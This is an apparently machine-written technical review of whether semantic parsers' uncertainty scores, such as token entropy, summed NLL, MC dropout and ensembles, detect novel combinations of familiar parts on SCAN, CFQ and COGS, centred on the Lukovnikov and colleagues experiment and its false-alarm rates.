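# Detecting new combinations of familiar parts in semantic parsing: what uncertainty scores catch and what they miss

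## Semantic parsing, new combinations and uncertainty scores

Semantic parsing translates a sentence into a structured expression of its meaning that a computer can execute. The output may be a database query in SQL, a query in SPARQL (a language for searching networks of facts), a logical formula or a sequence of actions. Researchers often call the output a program, whatever its notation. *Towards Compositionally Generalizable Semantic Parsing in Large Language Models* (Mannekote, 2024) lists several uses, including task-oriented dialogue, business software that turns questions into SQL, and information retrieval.

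Most current parsers are neural networks that learn from pairs of sentences and programs. They can misparse a sentence made entirely of familiar words if the words are arranged in a way that never occurred in training. The parser still returns a program, which often runs, so the user may receive a plausible answer to a different question. The parser also assigns probabilities to its own output, which a system can read with almost no extra computation. If these probabilities were reliably lower for unfamiliar arrangements, the system could withhold the doubtful programs. Lukovnikov, Däubener and Fischer (2021), in *Detecting Compositionally Out-of-Distribution Examples in Semantic Parsing*, were to their knowledge the first to test this.

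### From a sentence to a program

Take the question "Was M0 a screenwriter", where M0 is a placeholder for a person. Its program in SPARQL is:

`SELECT count(*) WHERE { M0 a ns:film.writer }`

The condition in braces matches a record that M0 is a film writer. The query counts the matches, and a count of zero means "no".

A sequence-to-sequence parser produces such a program with two connected networks. An encoder reads the sentence word by word and turns it into numerical vectors. A decoder then writes the program one token at a time, a token being a word, symbol or name in the program's vocabulary. At each step the decoder gives every token in that vocabulary a probability, which depends on the sentence and on the tokens already written. The system picks a token, usually the most probable one, appends it, and repeats until it picks a special token that ends the program. For a sentence x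 and a program y of T tokens, the probability of the whole program is the product of the steps:

P(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(y_T | x, y₁ … y_T₋₁)

In the example, the decoder makes the key choice after `M0 a`, where it must choose among film writers, directors, editors and other classes. Each later step is conditioned on the earlier choices, so a decoder that has picked the wrong class can still assign high probabilities to the rest of the query.

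Some parsers choose grammar rules instead of tokens. *Improving Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing* (Oren, Herzig and colleagues, 2020) describes this variant, which builds the program's syntax tree from the top down, so the program follows the grammar of the target language. The product formula stays the same, with rules in place of tokens.

### Familiar parts in a new arrangement

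Suppose a parser's training data contain "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", and a user then asks "Who produced Inception?" (an example from *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, by Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019). The training data include the "who" pattern, the verb and the film, but no "who" question about producing. An input like this is a novel combination. A compositional shift is a difference of this kind between whole datasets, in which the test data arrange familiar parts in new ways.

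Gu, Sadler and colleagues (2020) formalize the definition in *Beyond I.I.D* for questions over a knowledge base, a large store of linked facts. S_train is the set of relations, classes and functions that occur in the training programs, and S_q is the set that the program for question q needs. Under a compositional shift, every item in S_q is also in S_train, but training does not cover the particular program. If S_q contains any item outside S_train, the question requires what they call zero-shot generalization, where the parser must handle an element it has never seen. Entities do not count, so an unfamiliar film title in a familiar question does not make a new combination.

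New vocabulary and new domains therefore fall outside the definition. A question about television programmes is a zero-shot case if the parser has seen no programme-related class in training. *Recent Advances in Text-to-SQL* (2022) describes another zero-shot case, the "database split", in which the test questions concern databases absent from training. The distinction matters for detection because a simple lookup can find a word or class that never occurred in training, but not a new combination of familiar ones.

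Detecting new combinations differs from most research on unfamiliar inputs. According to *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), that research mainly looks for inputs whose correct label is missing from the training labels, such as a picture of a frog shown to a classifier of cats and dogs. The classifier cannot label the frog correctly, but a parser given "Who produced Inception?" may well be right because it has every token it needs.

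Unanswerable questions are a separate problem. Patidar, Faldu and colleagues (2022), in *Do I have the Knowledge to Answer?*, trace them to missing facts, an incomplete schema or the limited scope of the knowledge base. *Iterative Repair with Weak Verifiers for Few-shot Transfer in KBQA with Unanswerability* (2024) distinguishes gaps in the schema, where the class or relation that the program needs does not exist, from gaps in the data, where the parser can produce a correct program but the program returns no answer.

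Ferguson, Christensen and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying Domain Adjacent Instances for Semantic Parsers*, studied requests that stay on topic but exceed what the parser's programs can express. For example, an air-travel system that can only book, switch and cancel flights has no correct program for "Change my seat to 23A". They removed some predicates from eight domains and tested whether low confidence scores from SEMPRE, a 2013 parser, identified the requests that needed those predicates. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, detection using confidence scored between 0.573 and 0.738. A method that gave more weight to unexpected words and then compared the sentence with its nearest neighbours in the training data did better in seven of the eight domains. These results are weak evidence about novel combinations, because a request to change a seat tends to contain a telltale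 word, which a novel combination may lack.

### SCAN, CFQ and ways of dividing them

To study compositional shift, researchers need data whose parts they know. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, built SCAN for this purpose. It pairs 20,910 navigation commands, written in an artificial English of 13 words, with sequences drawn from 6 actions. "Jump" becomes JUMP, "jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP, and "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK. The grammar has no recursion, and each command has exactly one correct output.

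SCAN has several training-test splits. In the length split, the parser trains on the 16,990 commands that need at most 22 actions and is tested on the 3,920 that need 24 to 48. In the "jump" split, it trains on "jump" only as a bare command, along with every compound command for the other verbs, and is tested on compounds such as "jump twice". A random split is the control. Its test commands are also new: "jump opposite right after walk around right thrice" may be missing from training, but its two halves appear there many times in other commands. Unseen sentences alone therefore don't make a compositional shift, since every useful test set contains them.

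CFQ (Compositional Freebase Questions) is larger than SCAN and closer to ordinary language. Keysers and colleagues automatically generated its 239,357 questions, mostly about films and the people who make them, and paired each with a SPARQL query for the public knowledge base Freebase. An easy question is "Did Agustin Almodovar executive produce Deadfall", while a hard one may combine five verbs and five films. The generator uses 443 rules, compared with 38 for SCAN, and records which rules produced each question.

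For databases, the usual tool is the template split. Finegan-Dollak, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology* after noticing that standard test sets repeated queries from the training set with differently worded questions. They replaced every entity in a query with a typed variable, treated queries that then became identical as one template, and assigned each template with all its questions to either training or test. "What length is the Colorado?" and "How long is the Ohio?" share a template, so they always end up on the same side. They also built a simple system that could only choose a known template and fill its slots. It performed competitively with earlier neural parsers on several datasets under the standard division, but by design it cannot answer any question correctly when the test templates are new. The template split guarantees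 new program shapes, but not that the parts are equally common on both sides, or even that every column name in the test queries occurs in training.

Keysers and colleagues addressed that weakness with maximum compound divergence (MCD) splits. In their scheme the atoms are the individual generation rules and the compounds are combinations of rules, or more exactly subgraphs of the graph that records how the rules built a question. They weight the compounds so as not to count closely overlapping ones twice. If item k makes up a share pₖ of the training data and qₖ of the test data, the two divergences are:

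Atom divergence: D_A = 1 − Σₖ pₖ^0.5 · qₖ^0.5

Compound divergence: D_C = 1 − Σₖ pₖ^0.1 · qₖ^0.9

Both equal 0 when the two distributions match and 1 when they have no items in common. The exponents determine how much a difference in frequency counts. If an item accounts for 10% of the test data but only 1% of the training data, its contribution to the sum in the atom formula is more than two thirds lower than if it accounted for 10% of both. In the compound formula, the contribution is only about a fifth lower, and it vanishes only if the item is absent from training. Atoms should therefore be about equally frequent in the training and test data, while for compounds it mainly matters whether training contains them at all.

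A greedy algorithm builds the split from two empty sets, adding one question at a time to training or test. At each step it chooses the question that keeps D_A at or below 0.02 and makes D_C as high as possible. Because some of its choices are random, repeated runs produce different splits, and the standard benchmark uses three. Each CFQ split has 95,743 training, 11,968 validation and 11,968 test sentences, according to *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022). The highest compound divergence achieved on CFQ in Google's *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (2020) was about 0.7.

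| Way of splitting | CFQ: atom divergence | CFQ: compound divergence | SCAN: atom divergence | SCAN: compound divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.047 |
| By output length | 0.033 | 0.176 | 0.034 | 0.437 |
| By output template | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0.003 | 0.221 |
| MCD (three splits) | 0.020 | 0.694–0.713 | 0.014–0.020 | 0.734–0.736 |

These measurements by Keysers and colleagues show that splits called "compositional" can differ greatly. On CFQ, a template split barely changes the distribution of compounds between training and test, even though no test template occurs in training, whereas an MCD split changes it drastically. Detection results on the two kinds of split therefore measure different things.

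The neural parsers of the time failed on most of these splits but mastered the random ones. SCAN, at least, has since become easy for large language models. Mannekote cites a 2022 prompting method that solved at least 99% of every SCAN split with 14 worked examples.

### Uncertainty scores

The simplest scores use only the probabilities of the tokens that the parser has actually written. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a token is minus the natural logarithm of its probability, so a certain token scores 0 and an improbable one scores high. A detector can add these up or average them over the T tokens of the program:

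Summed NLL = −Σₜ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Average NLL = summed NLL / T

Token entropy takes in the alternatives as well. At step t it sums over every token v in the vocabulary:

Hₜ = −Σᵥ pₜ(v) · ln pₜ(v)

The entropy Hₜ is 0 when one token has all the probability and largest when all tokens are equally likely. A detector can use the average of Hₜ over the program or the maximum, which is the value of Hₜ at the least certain step.

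Comparing two ten-token programs shows how much this choice matters. In the first, every token has probability 0.95. In the second, nine tokens have probability 0.999 and one has 0.6. To calculate the entropies, we assume that one other token holds all the remaining probability at each step.

| Score | Ten tokens at 0.95 | Nine at 0.999, one at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Average NLL | 0.051 | 0.052 |
| Summed NLL | 0.513 | 0.520 |
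| Average token entropy | 0.199 | 0.074 |
| Maximum token entropy | 0.199 | 0.673 |
| Lowest token probability | 0.95 | 0.6 |

Average NLL is nearly the same for the two programs, though only one contains a seriously doubtful step. Average entropy even ranks the evenly confident program as less certain. The lowest token probability and the maximum entropy both identify the doubtful step. Averaging can hide the effect of a novel combination that disturbs one decision in a long query, such as the choice of a class or a join. This is not necessarily an error, because both programs have an overall probability of about 0.6. If these probabilities were accurate, the two programs would be wrong about equally often.

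The summed NLL grows with program length. If every token has probability 0.95, the average NLL is 0.051 for both a ten-token and a forty-token program, but the sum rises from 0.51 to 2.05 and the probability of the whole program falls from 0.60 to 0.13. This is reasonable for predicting errors, since a longer program has more chances to go wrong. In novelty detection, however, it can make a long but familiar program look new, or make the score look more effective than it is. In the MCD splits of CFQ, the average training program is only 73% to 84% as long as the average test program, so a score that rises with length gains some advantage even if the new combinations do not affect the token probabilities.

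All of these scores come from one network, which may assign high probability to a wrong program. Two methods instead average predictions over several passes or several networks. In MC dropout, the parser first generates a program as usual. The system then feeds the sentence and the finished program through the same network several times, each time with randomly chosen units switched off, and averages the probabilities at every step. An ensemble trains several networks separately and averages their predictions. A homogeneous ensemble repeats one architecture from different random starting points, and a heterogeneous one mixes architectures. Dropout needs no additional training, while an ensemble multiplies the training compute by the number of its members. A detector can compute any of the scores above from the averaged probabilities.

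Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, supply the theory for what an ensemble adds. They divide total uncertainty into data uncertainty, which belongs to the task itself (a sentence may have several good translations), and knowledge uncertainty, which comes from the model's lack of familiarity with the input. For a single token and M models, the split is:

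Total uncertainty = H[average of the M distributions]

Data uncertainty = average of the M separate entropies

Knowledge uncertainty = total uncertainty − data uncertainty

Knowledge uncertainty in this sense measures disagreement between models. For example, two models might assign probabilities to the verbs "direct" and "produce". If both give each verb 0.5, total uncertainty and data uncertainty are both 0.693, so knowledge uncertainty, the difference between them, is zero. If one model gives "direct" 0.99 and the other gives "produce" 0.99, the averaged distribution is again half and half, so total uncertainty is still 0.693. But each model's own entropy is only 0.056, so knowledge uncertainty is 0.637. A detector that uses only the averaged distribution cannot distinguish these two cases.

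The exact quantities cannot feasibly be computed for whole programs because they sum over every possible output. A vocabulary of 1,000 tokens allows 10⁶⁰ sequences of twenty tokens. Malinin and Gales approximate the quantities from the few best outputs that the ensemble already finds, and divide by length so that long sequences do not score as more uncertain merely for being long. They also introduce reverse mutual information, another measure of disagreement between the models. For each model, it divides the ensemble's probability for an output by that model's probability and takes the logarithm, then averages the results over the models. It grows when some models assign low probability to an output that the ensemble as a whole favours.

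### Novelty and error

An alarm can be meant to report either of two things. Novelty detection decides whether an input comes from outside the training distribution. Error detection decides whether the parser's output is wrong. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, formalize the difference for neural networks in general. A perfect novelty detector flags x exactly when x lies outside the training distribution, whichever model is in use. A perfect error detector flags x exactly when f(x), the model's output, differs from the correct answer, so it changes with the model. For a parser this gives four cases:

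| Input | Parsed rightly | Parsed wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Novel combination | Novelty detector flags it, error detector does not | Both flag it |
| Familiar combination | Neither flags it | Error detector flags it, novelty detector does not |

Detecting novel inputs differs from detecting parsing errors when the parser gets a novel input right or a familiar one wrong. For example, if a parser gets 70 of 100 novel inputs and 5 of 100 familiar inputs wrong, filtering out every novel input with a perfect detector would discard 30 correct programs and keep 5 wrong ones.

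Guérin and colleagues illustrate the point with photographs. A network classified 93.7% of the original images correctly and 80.4% after their brightness was doubled, but nobody can say objectively whether the brightened images are outside the distribution. They conclude that a safety monitor should be judged by the errors it catches. That advice is sound for a semantic parser when the aim is to avoid wrong answers, but novelty itself is still worth detecting for other aims, such as choosing which sentences to add to the training data.

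On the standard benchmarks, detecting new combinations is nearly the same task as detecting errors. Keysers and colleagues measured accuracies above 95% on random splits of CFQ and below 20% on the MCD splits, so the models got most familiar inputs right and most novel ones wrong. A score that separates the two groups well might be responding to either novelty or error.

Deciding what counts as an error also takes some care, because comparing query results can pass a wrong program that happens to return the right answer. Comparing the program text can reject a correct program, since there are often several ways to write the same query in SQL. In ATIS, a collection of questions about flights, Finegan-Dollak and colleagues found 141 groups of equivalent questions with differing SQL.

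### Measuring a detector

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. The positives are novel inputs in novelty detection and wrong programs in error detection. If two novel inputs score 0.9 and 0.4 and two familiar ones score 0.5 and 0.1, the novel input scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 75%. Guessing gives 50%. A value below 50% means the detector tends to score negatives above positives.

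AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are positive, and recall is the share of positives that the detector flags. Random guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the proportion of positives in the test set, so a score of 80% is no better than guessing if 80% of the inputs are novel. FPR90 is the share of familiar inputs flagged by mistake when the threshold is set to catch 90% of the novel inputs. It is closer to what an operator would notice. With an FPR90 of 20%, a system that handles 1,000 familiar questions raises 200 false alarms.

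These measures depend only on the order of the scores, not their size. Calibration depends on size. In a well-calibrated parser, about 80% of the programs given a confidence of 0.8 are right. A parser can rank programs well but be badly calibrated, or vice versa. For example, if it gave every wrong program 0.98 and every right one 0.99, it would rank them perfectly but be badly calibrated.

In selective prediction, the system uses uncertainty scores to decide whether to answer. It answers when its confidence passes a threshold and otherwise abstains, perhaps handing the question to a person. A stricter threshold yields fewer answers and, if the score is informative, more accurate ones. Malinin and Gales trace this trade-off with rejection curves, which are made by replacing a model's outputs with correct ones, starting with the most uncertain. They summarize each curve as a ratio that is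 0% for an uninformative score and 100% for a perfect one.

Their own experiments used translation and speech recognition, and in translation the best score depended on the task. With ensembles of ten English–German models, total uncertainty was better at detecting poor translations, with a ratio of up to 45.8% against 28.9% for the best measure of knowledge uncertainty. Measures of disagreement were better at detecting unfamiliar inputs, reaching an AUROC of 96.9% on English sentences with their words shuffled, while total uncertainty reached at most 84.5%. The models copied French sentences into the output with high confidence, so total uncertainty had an AUROC between 18.5% and 27.1%, far worse than guessing. Reverse mutual information still reached 80.7% on the same sentences.

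In speech recognition, the choice of measure made little difference to detecting unfamiliar recordings. Malinin and Gales think this is probably because speech models' output normally has very low uncertainty, which rises when recordings differ from the training data. Each recording has one correct transcription, and parsing datasets likewise pair each question with one intended program, so speech is the closer comparison in that respect. However, recordings also contain accents, background noise and other clues to their origin, which typed questions lack.

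## The SCAN and CFQ detection experiment

The experiment by Lukovnikov and colleagues remains the most direct test of whether a parser's uncertainty reveals novel combinations. They started from the known problem that neural networks sometimes give wrong answers with high confidence when an input is unlike their training data. If parsers always did this with new arrangements of familiar words, uncertainty scores would be useless for detecting them. In the experiment, the parsers mostly became less certain. On CFQ, the average token entropy of a single transformer gave an AUROC of 92.9%, and an ensemble of six networks raised it to 96.7%. However, the parsers also got most of the novel inputs wrong, which makes it harder to tell what the scores were measuring.

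### Parsers and test sets

The researchers trained two kinds of parser without pretraining them on other text. One was a transformer, which compares all the words of a sentence with one another at once. The other used gated recurrent units (GRUs), which read the words in order and update a running summary, plus an attention mechanism that lets the decoder look back at individual words. Both were small, with six layers in the transformer and two in the GRU parser. The SCAN results are averages over three training runs from different random starting points. Training on CFQ took so long that the researchers did only one or two runs per split, so small differences in the CFQ results mean little.

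To measure detection, the researchers needed familiar inputs that the parsers hadn't seen in training, as well as novel ones. They set aside a random 10% of each training set as familiar test inputs, trained on the rest, and counted every input in the benchmark's original test set as novel. The parsers weren't trained on any novel inputs, but in early trials on the MCD splits, the researchers used validation sets of novel inputs to decide when to stop training. This often selected a version from very early in training and gave poor, erratic results, so they switched to a fixed number of passes through the data, between 20 and 40.

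Besides the "jump" and MCD splits, the experiment included SCAN's "turn left" and length splits. The "turn left" split is built like the "jump" split, except that "turn left" is the command that appears only on its own in training. The transformer did much worse on the length split.

| Split | Familiar test inputs | Novel test inputs | Novel inputs the transformer parsed correctly | Novel inputs the GRU parsed correctly | AUPRC of random guessing |
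|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN "jump" | 1,300 | 7,700 | 0.4% | 0.2% | 86% |
| SCAN "turn left" | 2,000 | 1,200 | 90.0% | 62.8% | 38% |
| SCAN MCD (each of three) | 800 | 1,100 | 1.7% | 20.9% | 58% |
| CFQ MCD (each of three) | 9,600 | 12,000 | 17.0% | 9.4% | 56% |

On the familiar inputs, accuracy was near 100% for both datasets.

The last column gives the share of novel inputs in each test set. That share is about 86% on "jump", so the single GRU parser's AUPRC of 98.2% there is less impressive than it looks. Its FPR90 on the same split is 38.9%. AUROC and FPR90 do not depend on the mix of novel and familiar inputs, so they are safer for comparing splits.

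The "jump" data also contain repeats. The training, validation and test sets total about 22,500 commands, but SCAN has only 20,910 distinct ones. The extra commands are probably copies of the one-word command "jump", which Lake and Baroni repeated until it made up roughly 10% of the training set. Some copies would then have ended up among the familiar test commands, where they are very easy. They would make up only about a tenth of that set, so they cannot explain much of the result.

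The labels on the MCD splits are rough. Compound divergence in these splits is about 0.7, below the maximum of 1, so some test questions may consist largely of compounds that also occur in training. A detector that gives such a question a low score is counted as missing a novel input, even if the question is not very novel.

As a control, the researchers ran the detectors on SCAN's random split, whose test set is not compositionally different from its training set. The AUROC was 50%, no better than chance, so the detectors were not flagging commands merely because the parser had never seen them.

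### Detection by method

The published results cover two scores, average token entropy and summed NLL. The table gives AUROC and then FPR90 for average entropy, both as percentages.

| Method | SCAN "jump" | SCAN "turn left" | SCAN MCD | CFQ MCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One transformer | 99.5 / 1.4 | 86.7 / 40.8 | 88.1 / 43.5 | 92.9 / 18.7 |
| One GRU parser | 89.9 / 38.9 | 84.5 / 51.5 | 91.0 / 25.9 | 93.3 / 16.4 |
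| One transformer, MC dropout | 99.5 / 1.2 | 92.4 / 22.3 | 92.8 / 19.0 | 95.0 / 11.9 |
| One GRU parser, MC dropout | 90.1 / 34.3 | 87.2 / 47.7 | 93.5 / 17.7 | 94.5 / 12.7 |
| Five transformers | 99.9 / 0.2 | 98.5 / 4.2 | 96.8 / 7.2 | 95.9 / 8.0 |
| Five GRU parsers | 91.4 / 29.7 | 97.4 / 7.0 | 97.7 / 7.6 | 96.3 / 6.1 |
| One of each, MC dropout | 99.2 / 2.0 | 95.2 / 11.8 | 98.6 / 2.9 | 95.0 / 11.4 |
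| Three of each | 100 / 0.1 | 97.1 / 6.2 | 99.5 / 0.8 | 96.7 / 4.8 |

The novel programs are longer, which favours summed NLL, but length does not seem to explain the CFQ results, because average entropy did better than summed NLL there with all eight methods. Keysers and colleagues similarly found that accuracy correlated strongly with compound divergence (R² between 0.81 and 0.88) but only weakly with differences in length (0.11 to 0.22). On SCAN's MCD splits, summed NLL did help the single transformer, lowering its FPR90 from 43.5% to 29.0%.

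On CFQ, the single transformer had a false alarm rate of 18.7%. MC dropout with five passes reduced it to 11.9%, and an ensemble of five separately trained transformers reduced it to 8.0%. Ensembles did better than the single network in every column of the table. The largest improvement was on "turn left", where the transformer's FPR90 fell from 40.8% to 4.2%.

The researchers proposed the heterogeneous ensemble after noticing that the two architectures were good at detecting different kinds of novelty. They trained three transformers and three GRU parsers and averaged all six probability distributions at each step. A version that needs less compute uses one network of each kind. Each network generates a program, and the system rescores both programs with MC dropout and uses the higher of the two uncertainty scores.

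Mixing architectures helped most on SCAN's MCD splits, where FPR90 fell to 0.8%, compared with 7.2% for five transformers and 7.6% for five GRU parsers. On CFQ the improvement over five GRU parsers was small, from 6.1% to 4.8%. It may be partly due to the mixture having a sixth network, and one or two runs per split are too few to be sure. On "turn left", five transformers did better than the mixture. The mixture is useful mainly because it has no very bad result, and someone deploying a parser will rarely know in advance which kind of novelty to expect. Its FPR90 never exceeds 6.2% in the table, while five GRU parsers reach 29.7% on "jump" and transformers have trouble with long commands.

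All these ensemble scores come from the averaged distribution. The researchers did not measure disagreement between the networks. Disagreement measures helped Malinin and Gales in translation but hardly at all in speech recognition. They might add little here too, because a parser that is nearly always right on familiar inputs should have little uncertainty on those inputs for a disagreement measure to subtract. This is a guess, since nobody compared the two kinds of score on these splits.

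*Real-World Compositional Generalization with Disentangled Sequence-to-Sequence Learning* (2022) used disagreement among ten transformers to build a translation test set of novel combinations. The researchers ranked candidate sentences by reverse mutual information, discarded the 2,000 most uncertain and sampled 3,000 from the next 18,000. Because this procedure relies on disagreement as a sign of novelty, the test set is not fair evidence that disagreement detects novelty.

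### The transformer and the word "jump"

The two architectures differ most on the "jump" split. Both parse almost none of the novel commands correctly, but only the transformer's uncertainty scores are reliably high on them. Even an ensemble of five GRU parsers reaches an AUROC of only 86.6% with summed NLL and 91.4% with average entropy, so it often gives a wrong program about as much probability as a right one.

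This is a poor result for a split that should be easy. In training, "jump" appears only on its own, so every novel command contains a pair of adjacent words that never occurs in training, such as "jump twice" or "and jump". Checking commands against a list of the word pairs in the training data would catch all the novel ones, with few if any false alarms.

Lake and Baroni had examined a similar recurrent network trained on this split. They compared the vectors it uses to represent commands, on a similarity scale where 1 means the same direction. Among the training commands, the nearest neighbour of "run" was "look", at 0.73, while the nearest neighbour of "jump" was "run", at only 0.15. The network had evidently not learned that jumping is a similar kind of action to running. A detector based on these vectors might have flagged "jump" easily, but the GRU results suggest that the decoder is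 not always uncertain when a command's encoder vector is unlike the others.

The transformer represents word order by adding a learned vector for each position to the vector of the word there. In training, "jump" occurs only in first position, so a command such as "walk and jump" pairs the word with an unfamiliar position vector. The transformer might have been reacting to that pairing rather than to the new combination of words. To check this, Lukovnikov and colleagues added examples with "jump" in all the other positions, though they do not say whether these went into the training data or the test data. Detection became slightly worse, with an FPR90 of 4.6%, but was still far better than the GRU parser's. If the examples went into training, as the purpose of the check suggests, position explains only a small part of the transformer's lead.

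### Novelty or error

A score that responded only to errors would do very well on "jump", where practically every novel command leads to a wrong program. To see how well it would do elsewhere, imagine a detector that gives 1 to every wrong program and 0 to every right one, and assume that the parser gets all familiar inputs right. A wrongly parsed novel input then scores above every familiar input. A correctly parsed one ties with them, which counts as half. If w is the share of novel inputs that the parser gets wrong, the detector's AUROC for novelty is:

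AUROC = w + (1 − w) / 2

For the transformer on CFQ, w is 0.83, so the formula gives an AUROC of 91.5% for a score that identifies errors perfectly. The actual AUROC, using entropy, was 92.9%. Because these figures are nearly equal, we can't determine from the CFQ result whether entropy was tracking novelty or error.

On "turn left", the actual scores were well above those the formula gives. For the transformer, w is only 0.10 and the formula gives 55%, but the single transformer's entropy reached 86.7%. For the GRU parser, the formula gives 68.6%, and the actual score was 84.5%. Entropy must therefore have been higher on many novel commands that the parsers got right. This is the study's best evidence that uncertainty can reveal a new combination as such, though it comes from one split of an artificial language with 13 words.

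Lake and Baroni explain that parsers can handle these commands because the action LTURN often occurs in training as part of other commands, such as "walk left", so the decoder learns to use it in context. JUMP, by contrast, occurs in training only as the translation of the bare command.

Good novelty detection on "turn left" is a drawback for a system that should withhold wrong answers. An ensemble of five transformers detects the novel commands with an AUROC of 98.5%. A threshold that catches 90% of the 1,200 novel commands (1,080) also flags 84 of the 2,000 familiar ones. If the ensemble is as accurate as a single transformer, it gets only 120 novel commands wrong, so at least 960 of the 1,080 flagged novel commands have correct programs. Including the familiar commands, about nine in ten flagged commands would have correct programs.

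A stricter threshold might do better if the wrong programs have the highest scores, but Lukovnikov and colleagues did not measure error detection. Detecting errors could be difficult on this split because a detector may have to tell nearly identical commands apart. In one of Lake and Baroni's runs, all 45 errors were on commands that joined two parts, one of which was either "turn left" or "turn left thrice". The network handled "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but got "jump right and turn left" wrong.

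### False alarms when novel inputs are rare

More than half of the CFQ test questions were novel, but in a deployed system most questions may well be familiar, which makes false alarms more important. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions are novel and the threshold catches 45 of them (90%). With a single transformer's FPR90 of 18.7%, the system also flags about 178 of the 950 familiar questions, so only 45 of 223 flags, about 20%, are correct. With the heterogeneous ensemble's 4.8%, it flags about 46 familiar questions, and about 50% of the flags are correct.

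In general, if r is the share of novel inputs, the share of correct flags at this threshold is:

0.9r / (0.9r + FPR90 · (1 − r))

| Share of novel inputs | Correct flags, one transformer | Correct flags, three of each |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 16% |
| 5% | 20% | 50% |
| 20% | 55% | 82% |
| 56% (as in the experiment) | 86% | 96% |

An AUROC of 96.7% rather than 92.9% can therefore more than double the share of flags that are correct. When 5% of inputs are novel, FPR90 would have to fall to about 1.2% for four flags in five to be correct. The heterogeneous ensemble reached an FPR90 that low on "jump" and on SCAN's MCD splits, but not on "turn left" or CFQ.

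An operator needs a collection of novel inputs to set this threshold. With familiar data alone, the operator can fix the false-alarm rate, say at 5%, but will not know how many novel inputs go undetected. The rates in the experiment may also be optimistic for ordinary use. Programs generated the questions in both datasets, and the parsers made almost no mistakes on the familiar ones. Questions written by people contain typos and ambiguities, which can make a parser uncertain even when the combination is familiar.

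### COGS, SLOG and pretrained parsers

No one appears to have published a repeat of this experiment on COGS or SLOG, two later compositional datasets, or with a pretrained parser. COGS would be a natural place to try it. To build it, Kim and Linzen (2020) paired sentences from a fragment of English with logical forms. They tested transformers and recurrent networks much like those in the detection experiment. Their models' accuracy was 96% to 99% on familiar sentences and 16% to 35% on novel ones.

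The novel sentences in COGS fall into 21 labelled categories. According to *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (2026), 18 place words in existing structures where they have not occurred before, and the other three involve new structures. SLOG adds 17 structural categories with 1,000 test sentences each. Some of these test more than new combinations, because SLOG's training data contain no relative clauses or wh-questions. A detection experiment with these labels could show which kinds of novelty raise a parser's uncertainty.

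Pretraining makes it more important to know whether a score tracks novelty or error. Orhan (2021), in *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, compared T5-base, a pretrained text model of about 220 million parameters, to the same architecture trained from scratch. On the "jump" split, the pretrained model got 93.6% of the novel commands right and the model trained from scratch got none. On COGS, the figures were 83.3% and 32.3%. But on the "turn left" split, pretraining reduced accuracy from 67.6% to 55.2%.

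Parsers without pretraining can also learn to handle "jump". In *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models*, Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2022) made simple changes to the training data, and standard models then reached near-perfect accuracy on this kind of test. For such parsers, and for T5-base, a score that tracked only errors would detect the novel commands little better than guessing. Neither study measured uncertainty, so it is unknown whether entropy would still be high on "jump twice" once the parser can translate it.

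On CFQ, fine-tuned T5 models do much better than the 2021 parsers, but the published figures vary widely. *Simple and effective data augmentation for compositional generalization* (2024) reports an average of 79.4% over the three MCD splits, with 89.8% on the first and 74.7% on the second. Yao and Koller (2023), in *Predicting generalization performance with correctness discriminators*, got 57.8% and 22.9% on those two splits with T5-base.

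Yao and Koller's work is the closest thing to a repeat with a pretrained parser. They wanted to estimate a parser's accuracy on a test set without having the correct programs. One simple estimate is the parser's average confidence, where confidence means the probability of the whole program. It was much too high on CFQ and slightly too high on COGS:

| Test set | Average confidence of T5-base | Actual accuracy |
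|---|---|---|
| CFQ, first MCD split | 82.5% | 57.8% |
| CFQ, second MCD split | 74.0% | 22.9% |
| COGS, novel sentences | 96.6% | 91.4% |

A parser that is overconfident in this way can still detect novel inputs if its confidence is lower on them than on familiar ones, as it probably was here. Another of their estimates takes the parser's accuracy on familiar development data and subtracts the drop in confidence between those data and the test set. Comparing the two estimates shows that confidence and accuracy on familiar data were within half a point of each other. If accuracy there was close to 100%, as it was for the 2021 parsers, average confidence fell by roughly 17 points on the first MCD split and 26 on the second. These averages don't show how much the familiar and novel scores overlap, so they can't be used to calculate an AUROC.

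The same work suggests how well confidence separates right from wrong programs among novel inputs alone. On the second MCD split, Yao and Koller used the correct answers to find a confidence threshold that accepted about 84% of the right programs. Their figures imply that it also accepted slightly more than 40% of the wrong ones. They compared this with discriminators, separate networks that read the sentence and the program together and judge whether the program is correct. They trained the discriminators on mistakes the parser made before its own training was finished. Accepting a program when at least one of five discriminators approved it let through about the same share of right programs but only about a fifth of the wrong ones. The sentence and program together therefore contained information about errors that the parser's confidence did not reflect.

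## Detecting longer commands in SCAN

SCAN's length split produced the clearest miss in the experiment by Lukovnikov and colleagues. Their transformer parsed none of the longer commands correctly, yet its average entropy separated them from familiar commands with an AUROC of only 79.8%, its lowest on any split. The GRU parser also got most of them wrong, but its summed NLL had an AUROC of 97.7%. The transformer's tendency to end its programs too early probably explains part of the difference.

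### Length as a form of composition

In this split, every training command needs at most 22 actions and every test command needs at least 24. The commands differ much less in length than their programs do. In the version of the split that Keysers and colleagues measured, training commands had on average 86% as many words as test commands, but their programs had only 37% as many actions. For example, "jump around left thrice" is four words long but takes 24 actions, because "jump around left" means turning left and then jumping, four times over, and "thrice" repeats those eight actions three times.

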